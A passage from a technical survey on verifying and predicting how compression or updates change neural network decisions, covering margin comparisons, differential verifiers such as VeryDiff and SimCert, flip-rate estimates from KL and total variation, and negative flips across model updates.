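gap_F(x) − gap_G(x) = 2 × gap_G(x) − gap_G(x) = gap_G(x).

Wherever G is right throughout a region, this difference is positive, so F's margin exceeds G's. Swapping the networks makes the difference −gap_G(x), which is negative, so no proof that G's margin exceeds F's is possible. A tester who counted proofs in each direction would find that every proof favors F, the doubled copy.

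The proof is sound, since F is right wherever G is. Baninajjar and colleagues accordingly conclude that F is "at least as robust" as G in the region. The missing proof in the other direction is not evidence that F is strictly more robust. The same doubt applies to the 42 and 20 percent, which may partly reflect a difference in logit scale between the two adversarially trained networks. The evidence that one of these networks is more robust comes from certified accuracy at 0.04, which does not depend on logit scale.

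A tester can often recover the missing proof by weighting one of the gaps. The argument for F being right wherever G is right works just as well if

gap_F(x) > c × gap_G(x)

for any positive number c, because the right-hand side is still positive wherever G is right. Suppose now that G is the doubled copy and F is the original, so that gap_F is half of gap_G. With c = 1 the proof fails. With c = 0.4 the difference is 0.5 × gap_G − 0.4 × gap_G = 0.1 × gap_G, which is positive, and the proof goes through. The tester can try several values of c and keep any success. The number of successes at a single value still depends on the scale of the logits.

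### Checking decisions without comparing margins

Baninajjar and colleagues mention an alternative that removes the problem of scale. Instead of minimising the difference between the gaps, the solver minimises F's gap alone and considers only inputs on which G's gap is positive:

minimise gap_F(x), subject to gap_G(x) > 0 and the same constraints as before.

If the minimum is positive for every rival, F is right wherever G is right. Multiplying either network's logits by a positive number changes neither the sign of the objective nor the set of inputs that satisfy the constraint. We can therefore prove that the doubled copy is right wherever its original is right, and vice versa, as we should be able to for two networks with identical decisions.

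The check on decisions is also a weaker requirement than the comparison of margins. If F's gap is 1 and G's gap is 2 throughout the region, F passes the check on decisions because it is always right, but it fails the comparison of margins because its margin is smaller than G's. The check on decisions is enough for the buyer of a compact seizure detector. The comparison of margins is useful to someone who also wants to limit how much confidence the compact network loses, in which case both networks' logits should be on a comparable scale.

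Suppose G's gap is at least zero somewhere in the relaxed problem's region. Then, by linear programming duality, the smallest value of F's gap where G's gap is at least zero equals the highest lower bound on gap_F − c × gap_G that any weight c ≥ 0 gives. The check on decisions therefore finds the best weight without the tester having to guess it.

The paper's experiments all compare margins, so they don't show how many more images the check on decisions would settle. The triangles around the ReLUs and the slack they introduce are the same in both versions.

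### Tracking the difference through every layer

Differential verification reduces this slack by tracking the difference between two networks layer by layer. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced an early tool of this kind and found that leading verifiers of the time struggled to prove even that two identical networks were the same.

Suppose a layer in F has weights W and biases b, and the matching layer in G has W′ and b′. If the values entering the layers are h in F and h′ in G, the difference between the results is

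(Wh + b) − (W′h′ + b′) = (W − W′)h + W′(h − h′) + (b − b′).

The term (W − W′)h is the new difference that this layer introduces, and W′(h − h′) carries forward the difference from earlier layers. Both are small if compression has barely changed the weights. For example, one connection might have a weight of 2.0 in F and 1.9 in G, with the same value h, between 0 and 10, entering both. Bounding the two outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 19, which allow a difference anywhere from −19 to 20. The formula gives 0.1h, which lies between 0 and 1. If the networks are identical, every term is zero, so the proof is immediate.

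The difference between two ReLU outputs must again be approximated. *NeuroDiff* (2020) bounds this difference more tightly than *ReluDiff*. It also adds variables for neurons whose difference bounds have accumulated large errors, so that later layers can cancel some of the error.

Both tools are designed for networks with matching structures, so they suit quantisation better than pruning or distillation. They prove that the outputs of two networks differ by at most a chosen amount ε in either direction, rather than comparing the networks' margins. A small difference in outputs can still reverse a decision if the leading options are nearly tied. The method of Baninajjar and colleagues compares only the final logits, so it can handle a seven-layer network and its one-layer student without matching neurons, but it can't use similarities between the layers.

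*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces a faster differential verifier, VeryDiff. At each layer, VeryDiff represents the possible values as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point can move by a limited amount. It computes one zonotope for each network and another for the difference between them. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the input region in half and tries again. The paper compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks, on proving that the outputs of pruned networks stay within ε of those of the originals. For α,β-CROWN, each pair of networks was joined into one larger network that computes the difference.

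| Test | Number of questions | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 306 | 150 | 121 |
| MNIST | 701 | 352 | 175 |

α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples on MNIST, with 110 against 62, probably because it includes an attack. Running both tools would therefore settle more questions than running either alone.

### Why tracking differences does not help with decisions

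Teuber and colleagues expected the tighter bounds to help prove that two networks always choose the same option. Instead, tracking the difference slowed the verifier down because of the property being proved rather than the verifier itself.

Suppose VeryDiff has shown that gap_F − gap_G lies between −1 and 1. At an input where G's gap is 0.1, F's gap could be as low as −0.9, so the bound cannot rule out a changed decision. A check on decisions has to include such inputs, because it must cover every input where G's gap is above zero. If the check covers only inputs where G's gap is at least 1.5, the bound is enough, because F's gap is then at least 0.5.

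Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network, G, is confident. If G gives its chosen option a probability of at least 0.9, each rival has at most 0.1. The chosen option is then at least 9 times as probable as any rival, so the logit gap between them is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. For a general threshold t, the gap is at least ln(t / (1 − t)). The verifier then needs to prove only that F makes the same choice wherever G's gap is that large.

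This condition is exact for two options but looser for more than two. With five options and a gap of ln 9 over each of the other four, the leading option has probability 9 / (9 + 4), or about 0.69. The proof then has to cover some inputs on which G is only about 69 percent confident, so it is harder to find but still valid.

In comparisons of networks that classify particle collisions with their pruned and retrained versions, VeryDiff proved 77 statements of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the statements both tools proved, VeryDiff's median speed was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN. Some of the guarantees cover very little, because for three networks both tools succeeded only at a threshold of 0.9999999, which excludes any input on which the original network is not almost certain.

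Differential verification, which tracks differences between the networks, can tighten bounds on relative output margins but helps little in checking decisions. The quantity gap_F − gap_G is a difference between the two networks' outputs, so bounds from a tool like VeryDiff apply to it directly. A lower bound of −1 would show that F's gap falls short of G's by at most 1 throughout the region. However, this comparison depends on the scale of the logits, while the check on decisions does not.

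### How large the networks can be

The networks in these studies are small by current standards. The table lists the largest fully connected networks from four of the studies, including one whose tool compares a network with itself.

| Method | What it tries to prove | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Baninajjar and colleagues | one network's margins exceed another's around an image | 7 layers of 200 neurons |
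| VeryDiff | two networks' outputs or confident decisions agree | 3 layers of 1,024 |
| SimCert | two networks' outputs agree on most of a region | 5 layers of 2,048 |
| TwoSafe | one network treats similar inputs alike | layers of up to 500, or 6 layers of 50 |

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) extends differential verification to pruned networks by replacing each deleted neuron with one that always outputs zero, so that the two networks' layers match again. It also proves that the outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a chosen share of a region, such as 99.99 percent, rather than everywhere in it.

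SimCert tested a CIFAR-10 network with 5 percent pruning, allowing changes to 30 randomly chosen pixels and setting ε to 0.075. It certified changes of up to 0.372 at the 99.99 percent level, while NeuroDiff, which allows no exceptions, reached 0.310 on the same network. Accepting exceptions made the certified region about 20 percent larger, but NeuroDiff could also handle a network of this size without them. The 99.99 percent figure depends on inputs being spread randomly over the region. That is reasonable for sensor noise but not for an attacker, who would look for inputs in the remaining 0.01 percent.

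Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) present TwoSafe in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. It adapts VeryDiff's approach to two similar inputs passing through one network. TwoSafe covers pairs of inputs from a wide region, which is much harder than covering copies of one image. The earlier method they compare it with handled about 15 ReLUs.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studies one network with two inputs. Its tool splits a problem by which of the two inputs gives a neuron the larger value, whereas most verifiers split by whether a ReLU is on or off. On 817 problems, this solved more cases than splitting on individual neurons. A verifier for two networks also tracks differences between matching neurons, so it could use the same idea, but these experiments do not test that.

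The largest network in the table has about 23 million weights, some 300 times fewer than a language model with seven billion parameters. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), α,β-CROWN has to fit the weights and the bounds it computes onto a single processor. One layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Spreading the calculation over several processors eases that limit but does not tighten loose bounds.

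Some equivalence checks work on large models, but they do not compare the margins of two models with different weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), for example, checks whether implementations of the same model in different software frameworks perform the same computation, which can catch a programming error when engineers move a model from one framework to another.

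## Predicting which decisions a change to the model will flip

Proofs do not yet scale to language models, but engineers can still estimate how many decisions a change such as quantisation will flip and which inputs are most at risk. The estimate treats the change as random noise added to each top-two margin. It counts every change in the top option as a flip, whether or not either answer is right.

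### The flip probability of a single decision

Suppose that a model's two leading options are m logits apart and that a change to the model moves this gap by e. The new gap is m + e, so the runner-up takes the lead if e is below −m. If e follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits:

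| Top-two margin | Margin divided by noise | Probability of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003% |

A decision with a margin of 0 has a 50 percent chance of flipping, and doubling the margin from 1 to 2 makes a flip about 700 times less likely. In the refund example, the margin of 1.15 gives a flip probability of about 1.1 percent. The formula works across pairs of models whose logits are on different scales, because multiplying all logits by ten, before and after the change, multiplies both m and s by ten and keeps their ratio the same.

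The noise in the gap depends on how correlated the errors in the two logits are. If each logit has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.35, the gap has noise of about 0.5. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, most of the error cancels and the noise falls to 0.22. At a margin of 0.25, this lowers the probability of a flip from 31 to 13 percent.

Xiao and Cao (2026) describe a case of such cancellation in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* Vector search represents texts or images as lists of numbers and finds the stored items closest to a query. Rotating the lists before storing them with two bits per number made the approximate distances rank items more accurately, raising the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.91. But the share of nearest-neighbour comparisons that flipped also rose, from 5.8 to 8.8 percent. One reason is that the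 errors in the two compared distances cancelled less, because their correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.44, although the rotation also changed the size and bias of the errors.

Xiao and Cao also prove a bound that does not assume a bell curve. For any cut-off τ,

probability of a flip ≤ (share of margins at or below τ) + (share of errors of size τ or more).

An input can flip only if its margin is at most τ or its error is larger than τ. In the two-bit data, 48.6 percent of comparisons with margins below a quarter of the noise flipped, while none of the 309 comparisons with margins above five times the noise did.

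### The flip rate over many inputs

The number of flips on a test set depends on how many inputs have margins near zero. Let ρ be the density of margins at zero, which is the share of inputs per logit of margin. If ρ is 0.1, about 1 percent of inputs have margins below 0.1 logits. A shift of size a towards the boundary flips the inputs with margins below a, which make up a share ρ × a of the test set. If half of all shifts go towards the boundary and half go away from it, then

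flip rate ≈ ρ × (mean absolute shift) / 2.

With a density of 0.1 and a mean absolute shift of 0.4, the flip rate is 0.1 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.02, or 2 percent. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has the same mean absolute shift, and adding up the formula for single decisions, Φ(−m/0.5), over margins of this density also gives 2 percent.

This rule assumes that the size of the shift does not depend on the margin and that the density stays roughly constant across the range that typical shifts can cross. Under these assumptions, 98 percent of the flips in the example come from inputs with margins below 1. These inputs make up a tenth of the test set, so an engineer could find nearly every flip by running the altered model on that tenth alone. But the answer would stay the same on about four in five of these inputs, and the original model's margins cannot show which ones will flip.

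Two models with the same accuracy can have very different densities of small margins, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each output margin. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. The first has 100 inputs with top-two margins below 1 logit and the second has 300, spread evenly over that range. Their densities are 0.1 and 0.3 per logit, so noise of 0.5 logits flips about 20 decisions in the first and 60 in the second. Even then, both classifiers stay at 90 percent accuracy if as many flips correct an error as cause one.

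Doubling all logits halves the density of margins and doubles the shifts in them, so only the product of density and shift is comparable between models.

The share of decisions with small margins also depends on the inputs. In Laya, the encoder that Khan and Tiwari compressed, 4 percent of the synthetic items that resembled its training data had margins below 1, compared with 59 percent of the public benchmark questions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3 percent of decisions on the synthetic items and 21.4 percent on the benchmark questions. An engineer who measured flips only on familiar items would expect far too few on unfamiliar ones.

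### Two measures of how far the probabilities moved

Reports on compressed language models rarely give margins. They more often give a divergence, a single number that measures how far the altered model's probabilities are from the original's. Two divergences matter for predicting flips.

- Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move between options to turn one model's probabilities into the other's. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences.
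- KL divergence is the average logarithm of each option's original probability divided by its new one, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero when the models agree exactly, and it grows fast if the new model gives very little probability to an option that the original favoured.

Two invented decisions with two options each show that neither number settles whether a particular decision flipped:

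| Original probabilities | New probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.010 | flips |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.020 | stays |

Over many decisions, total variation is a good guide to the flip rate. Felicio (2026) measured both in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 altered copies of 19 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several kinds of quantisation and pruning, the removal of layers, and random noise in the weights. Each copy and its original processed the same text, so their choices of the next token always followed identical words. The flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05, and for 95 percent of copies it was between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.02 therefore implies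 a flip rate of about 2.1 percent, usually between 1.8 and 2.6 percent.

The case of two options shows why the ratio is close to one. The leader's probability rises from 0.5 towards 1 as its margin grows from zero. When the margin shifts slightly, the total variation is the change in this probability, which equals the size of the shift times the slope of the curve. Integrated over all margins, the slope gives the curve's total rise, 0.5. If margins have a constant density ρ, the mean total variation is therefore ρ × (mean absolute shift) × 0.5, which is also the formula for the flip rate.

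Real models depart from this case in two ways. The density of margins falls as margins grow, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that the two effects largely offset each other, but no theorem guarantees this. A much weaker result can be proved. A decision flips only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the two leading probabilities. This is because the old leader's loss and the new leader's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. The resulting upper bound on the flip rate is about six times the rate that a typical copy produced.

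Felicio also tested the rule based on density and shift directly. At the median, 50.4 percent of shifts went towards the boundary, so the factor of one half is sound. On each of five kinds of text, the median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09. This confirms the counting, but it isn't a forecast, because the mean shift came from running the altered copies.

### Why KL is harder to read

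A small change to a model shifts the gap between two logits in proportion to the change's size, but KL grows with the square of that size. Flips therefore grow roughly as the square root of KL, and halving the flip rate requires cutting KL to a quarter. When a developer advertises a lower KL, the flip rate has probably fallen by a smaller proportion. Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit weights. Felicio found that these had 29 to 57 percent of the KL of ordinary 4-bit copies, but 55 to 77 percent of the flips.

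The flip rate at a given KL also differs between models and texts, by a factor of about four. At a KL of 0.01, it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 percent. Most of this variation arises because the square root is taken after KL has been averaged over all tokens. If 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01, the average KL is 0.01 and the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have a KL of 0, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.01. Solutions to school mathematics problems are closer to the second case because most of their tokens are nearly certain, so they have fewer flips than ordinary prose at the same reported KL.

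KL reliably predicts which of two copies of the same model has the higher flip rate when both are tested on the same text. Among pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent, KL ranked the copies in the wrong order in only 0.2 percent of cases. When the copies came from different models and texts, KL ranked them wrongly in 10.8 percent of cases, and total variation did so in 1.3 percent.

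### Predictions fixed in advance

Felicio found many of these patterns while analysing the data, so the two tests with predictions recorded beforehand are more valuable. The first tested eight of the original 19 models on a new kind of text, Python programs.

| Prediction | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Flips divided by total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
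| Mean total variation is 0.44 to 0.51 times the mean root of each token's KL | 4 of 8 |
| The unevenness of KL across tokens predicts flips per root of KL to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration stays within 5.5% of one curve relating KL to flips | 0 of 8 |

The range allowed for total variation was wide, but the observed ratios fell between 0.98 and 1.05. Only 38 percent of the original model and text pairs would have met the last prediction, which was stricter than the pattern Felicio had claimed. Even so, deviations from the KL curve were about three times as large on code as on the earlier texts.

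The second test used three models from outside the study and included quantised models running on real low-precision software, whereas most of the 802 copies only simulated the rounding. For 37 of these 38 models, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29. Two stricter predictions failed. The first was that the median ratio on code would be at least 0.99, but it was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite. The second was that total variation would predict the flips on one kind of text from those on another with a median error of at most 10 percent. The errors were 9.5, 9.8 and 15.6 percent, against 34 to 53 percent for KL. An 8-bit floating-point format gave invalid outputs in 10 of 12 runs, so the test provides little evidence about that format.

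Total variation is therefore precise enough to separate a flip rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent, but not from one of 2.2 percent. An engineer who can run both models is better off counting the flips, which takes no more computation than measuring a divergence. The conversion is useful for interpreting divergences that others have published.

Total variation also predicted the flip rate between separately trained models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts those that match its own choices. For 20 draft models from the same family as the larger model, the predictions had an average error of 3.6 percent.

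A flip rate doesn't measure how much harm the flips do. Felicio compared two pruned copies of one Gemma model that had the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Exact ties from low-precision logits

Some flips have little to do with the change under study. Many language models compute their logits in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can represent are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. In Felicio's models, the share of positions with an exact tie for first place ranged from 0.15 to 6.21 percent, with a median of 1.16 percent. The answer then depends on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, and the slightest change can reverse it.

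Ties account for most of the flips when the change to the model is very small. They also distort the density of margins at zero, because many margins are exactly zero and none lie between zero and the first step of the grid. Felicio's estimate of the density was negative, which is impossible, for 50 of 54 model-text pairs. Computing only the final layer in 32-bit precision solves the problem.

### How well margins rank the flips

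The noise model also predicts that small margins flip first and that the flip probability follows a bell curve. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs Under Parallel Decoding*. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over many steps, often several at a time. The researchers quantised two such models, LLaDA and Dream, to 4 bits and gave them 400 school mathematics questions. At each step, they gave a full-precision copy the same half-finished text and counted a flip wherever the copy would have chosen a different token.

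| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 102,400 | 99,200 |
| Chance that a flipped token had a smaller margin than an unflipped one | 98.7% | 93.9% |
| Flip rate at margins below 0.1 | 47% | 51% |
| Average error of the Gaussian curve | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |

At margins near zero, the flip rates are close to the 50% that the formula predicts. The curve's good fit is weaker evidence, because the researchers fitted its noise level to the same flips, but it does show that the bell curve has about the right shape. When they set the noise level before choosing a quantiser, the curve ranked the tokens well but predicted too many flips.

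In these models, the decoder screens decisions by margin. It normally writes a token only if its probability is at least 0.9, which for two options means a lead of at least 2.2 logits. If no blank qualifies, it writes the most probable token anyway. These forced choices made up 16.5 percent of LLaDA's tokens but 97.1 percent of the flips that survived into the final answer. For Dream, the figures were 29.2 and 88.8 percent. Using the full-precision copy's choices only for these tokens, and for a few others in Dream that also bypass the threshold, repaired 62 of the 69 answers that quantisation had broken.

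Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantised language models for social bias and also found that uncertain responses were more likely to change than confident ones, by a factor of 3 to 11. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined which options the flipped decisions changed to. If noise mostly promotes the runner-up, a quantised model should repeat mistakes the original model already made occasionally. In agents that choose which software tool to call, the patterns of wrong tool names before and after quantisation had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18 percent of the failures were new.

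### Does quantisation shrink margins or shift them?

Noise with a mean of zero leaves the average margin unchanged, but quantisation often lowers it. A more general model fits a straight line,

new margin = c × old margin + b + noise,

so the probability of a flip becomes Φ(−(c × m + b)/s). Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* that quantisation shrinks margins roughly linearly, with c usually below 1. According to Khan and Tiwari, they report that this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models.

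Khan and Tiwari tested the same idea on Laya and found a shift instead. They fitted the line to half of their 1,494 synthetic items and used it to predict the flips in the other half. The last column gives the chance that a flipped item had a smaller original margin than an unflipped one.

| Bits per weight | Slope c | Offset b | Noise s | Flips observed | Flips predicted | Ranking by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
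| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 97% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% | 78% |

The slope stays close to 1 at every precision, while the offset falls and the noise grows. The predictions are within about 1.6 points of the actual values, but at 6 bits and below they are all too low, and at 5 bits they miss a third of the flips.

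Shrinkage alone flips no decisions, because the leading option keeps its lead. Multiplying a margin of 0.4 by 0.74 leaves 0.30, but subtracting 0.43 leaves −0.03 and flips the decision. At a margin of 4, the same shrinkage removes 1.04 logits, while the shift still removes only 0.43. A shift therefore matters more for flips, and shrinkage matters more to a system that acts only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. At 4 bits, an item with an original margin of 2 has an 11 percent chance of flipping, but a forecast that ignored both shrinkage and shift would give 6 percent.

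Xu and colleagues found that the gap between the top two logits shrank in their diffusion models. With one quantiser, the average gap in LLaDA fell by 26 percent, although the overall spread of the logits stayed the same. They attribute this to noise that is nearly independent across logits. With thousands of tokens below the top one, the noise raises a few of their logits a lot by chance, and the highest of these ends up closer to the top logit.

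The same mechanism could shift margins downward in Laya, because Khan and Tiwari measured each new margin against whichever rival was strongest after the change. If two rivals are tied and each receives independent noise of 0.5 logits, the stronger one ends up, on average, 0.28 logits above where they both started, so the leader's margin shrinks even though the noise in every logit has a mean of zero.

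The two findings need not conflict. Laya chooses from a short list of options, while a language model chooses from a whole vocabulary, and Xu and colleagues also quantised the intermediate values, which Khan and Tiwari's rounding did not change. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so an engineer should fit both the slope and the offset on the model in question.

### Where prediction fails

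The rule based on density and shift has no upper limit. With a density of 0.1, it predicts that a mean shift of 20 logits will flip 100 percent of decisions, and it predicts more than 100 percent for larger shifts. The square-root relation with KL also becomes less accurate once KL exceeds 1, when about 21 percent more decisions flip than it predicts. With 2-bit weights, 94 to 100 percent of decisions flip and the relation no longer holds, although the ratio of flips to total variation stays within 25 percent of its usual value. Large changes also make the original margins less informative. The ranking in Laya fell from 99 percent at 8 bits to 78 percent at 3 bits.

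Removing parts of a model can make predictions of flips inaccurate even when few decisions change. Deleting several of Laya's top layers flattened its probabilities but left most decisions unchanged, so total variation predicted flips poorly. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 0.07 for layer deletion, against 0.92 for rounding on familiar items. But when Felicio removed layers from language models, they stayed within about 6 percent of the curve relating KL to flips for other alterations.

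The type of input can matter as much as the type of change. On the public benchmark questions, where many of Laya's options were nearly tied, the same ratio for rounding was 1.83, whereas Khan and Tiwari had predicted a value below 0.6.

The top-two margin leaves out every option below second place. Suppose that three options have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, and that the change adds normal noise with a standard deviation s of 0.5 to each gap. The second option then has a 16 percent chance of overtaking the leader, and the third has a 12 percent chance. Adding up Φ(−gap/s) over all rivals gives an upper limit of 27 percent on the chance that the leader loses its place. The true chance is lower if both rivals sometimes overtake it at once.

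In Felicio's data, swaps between the top two tokens made up a median of 92 percent of flips when KL was below 0.05, and 87 percent when KL ranged up to 0.25. Flips to a third token grew faster than the square root of KL in all 42 pairs of model and text with 32-bit logits. A forecast based only on the margin between the top two tokens therefore misses more flips as the change gets larger.

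## Checking an updated model for lost robustness

Before releasing an update, engineers can run both models on the same inputs and count flips directly. Negative flips matter most because users notice when something that used to work stops working. But a model can become much easier to fool without any negative flips, so a release check also has to measure margins.

### The negative flip rate

The negative flip rate is the share of inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Suppose that an old model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and its update gets 920 right:

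| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

The update gains 50 inputs and loses 30, so accuracy rises by two points even though 3 percent of inputs regress. Accuracy would be the same if the update had gained 20 inputs and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 80.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers. It divides by all inputs, which gives 3 percent here. Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs the old model got right, which gives 3.3 percent. The two rates differ more when the old model's accuracy is low. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice knowledge test, the 365 lost questions made up 29.3 percent of those Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly but 12.2 percent of all questions. The measure is still commonly used, and *Multimodal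 Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers also apply it to language models after training on human preferences.

Some negative flips occur even when a model is merely retrained. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of images. If half of these differences are losses, replacing one copy with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2 percent.

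Positive-congruent training reduces such flips by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty grows with the distance between the new model's logits and the old model's, and it counts six times as much on images the old model got right. For a smaller ImageNet classifier trained twice, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent and raised the error rate only from 30.3 to 30.5 percent. When every image had the same weight, as in ordinary distillation, the negative flip rate was 3.90 percent.

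### Robust negative flips

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) count robust negative flips as well as clean ones, because clean negative flips, which occur on unaltered inputs, cannot show whether a model has become easier to attack. A robust negative flip is an input that the old model gets right under every change up to a stated size, but that the new model gets wrong under at least one of those changes. They attack each model separately, because a change that fools one may not fool the other.

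The count can be too high or too low, depending on the attack. If the attack misses a weakness in the old model, the update can appear to lose robustness that the old model never had, and if it misses one in the new model, a real loss goes unnoticed.

Angioni and colleagues took seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, numbered them from least to most robust, and tested every replacement of one by another. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust overall, roughly 2 to 6 percent of images were robust negative flips. For example, replacing model 3 with model 5 raised robust accuracy from 58.45 to 59.35 percent, a net gain of 18 of the 2,000 test images. The update gained robustness on 144 images and lost it on 126.

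### Training an update to keep its robustness

Robustness-congruent adversarial training, or RCAT, tries to prevent these losses. It starts from the new, more robust model, called the source, and trains it further. For each training image with correct label y, an attack looks for an altered copy x′ that makes the following loss as large as possible. Training then adjusts the model f to reduce it:

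γ × L(y, f(x′)) + α × D(f(x′), source(x′)) + β × [old model right at x′] × D(f(x′), old(x′))

- L is a standard classification loss such as cross-entropy, so the first term rewards the correct answer on the altered image.
- D is half the squared Euclidean distance between two models' logits. The second term keeps the updated model close to the source, which preserves the source's robustness.
- The bracket equals 1 if the old model is right on the altered image and 0 otherwise. The third term therefore pulls the updated model towards the old one only where the old one is right.

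The three weights add up to 1. Angioni and colleagues tried γ values of 0.05 and 0.1, so most of the weight was on imitating the two existing models. Because D compares raw logits, the second and third terms can conflict when those models' logits differ in scale, even if their decisions agree.

They tested RCAT on ten updates in which the new model was both more accurate and more robust: 1→5, 1→7, 2→3, 2→5, 3→4, 3→5, 3→7, 4→5, 5→7 and 6→7. They left out four others that had few robust negative flips. The baselines were plain replacement without further training, PCT, and PCAT, a version of PCT that trains on attacked images. The table gives averages over the ten updates.

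| Method | Error | Clean negative flips | Robust error | Robust negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| PCT | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| PCAT | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

PCT gives the best results on unaltered images but reduces robustness the most. In the update from model 2 to model 5, it lowered the error from 12.9 to 5.4 percent and clean negative flips from 3.3 to 1.1 percent. Someone who tested only on unaltered images would have accepted the update, even though robust error had risen from 41 to 84 percent.

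RCAT largely preserved robustness, but it barely reduced robust negative flips. Their average rate fell by 0.18 points, or fewer than four images in 2,000, and rose in three of the ten updates. RCAT more clearly reduced clean negative flips, by one third. Its accuracy was no lower than with plain replacement, but about 3 points lower than with PCT. Every setting gave the old model's term a weight of at least 0.2, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from that term rather than from the extra training.

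A model can also lose robustness to one kind of attack while it learns to resist another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports this for CIFAR-10 models fine-tuned on a new attack alone. A release check should therefore still include the attacks that earlier versions were trained to resist.

### What margins add to flip counts

Margins reveal inputs that the new model still gets right but with less room than before. Suppose that an update changes four boundary distances as follows, and that the tester counts robust negative flips at 0.03:

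| Image | Old distance | New distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | wrong answer | clean negative flip |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.020 | robust negative flip |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.035 | no flip |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.060 | no flip |

Image 3 has lost the most distance, but neither count includes it. Counting at 0.05 would include image 3 but miss image 2. An input is a robust negative flip at every size from its new distance up to its old one, so a count at one size can miss some losses. Subtracting the new distance from the old one for each image finds them all.

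In the flip-probability formula, the risk from the next change to the model depends on the margin that remains, not on how much was lost. An input whose margin falls from 0.090 to 0.035 is no more fragile than one whose margin was 0.035 all along. A large drop on one kind of input is still worth investigating, because it suggests that the update has changed how the model handles that kind of input.

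### Regressions between language-model versions

Recent studies that compare language models question by question find that updated models lose many correct answers even when accuracy changes little. Sheng and Lu tested five updates within model families. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 points, but the new model failed 277 of the 951 questions that the old model had answered correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) had earlier found more of these losses, called negative flips, in updates that brought smaller gains.

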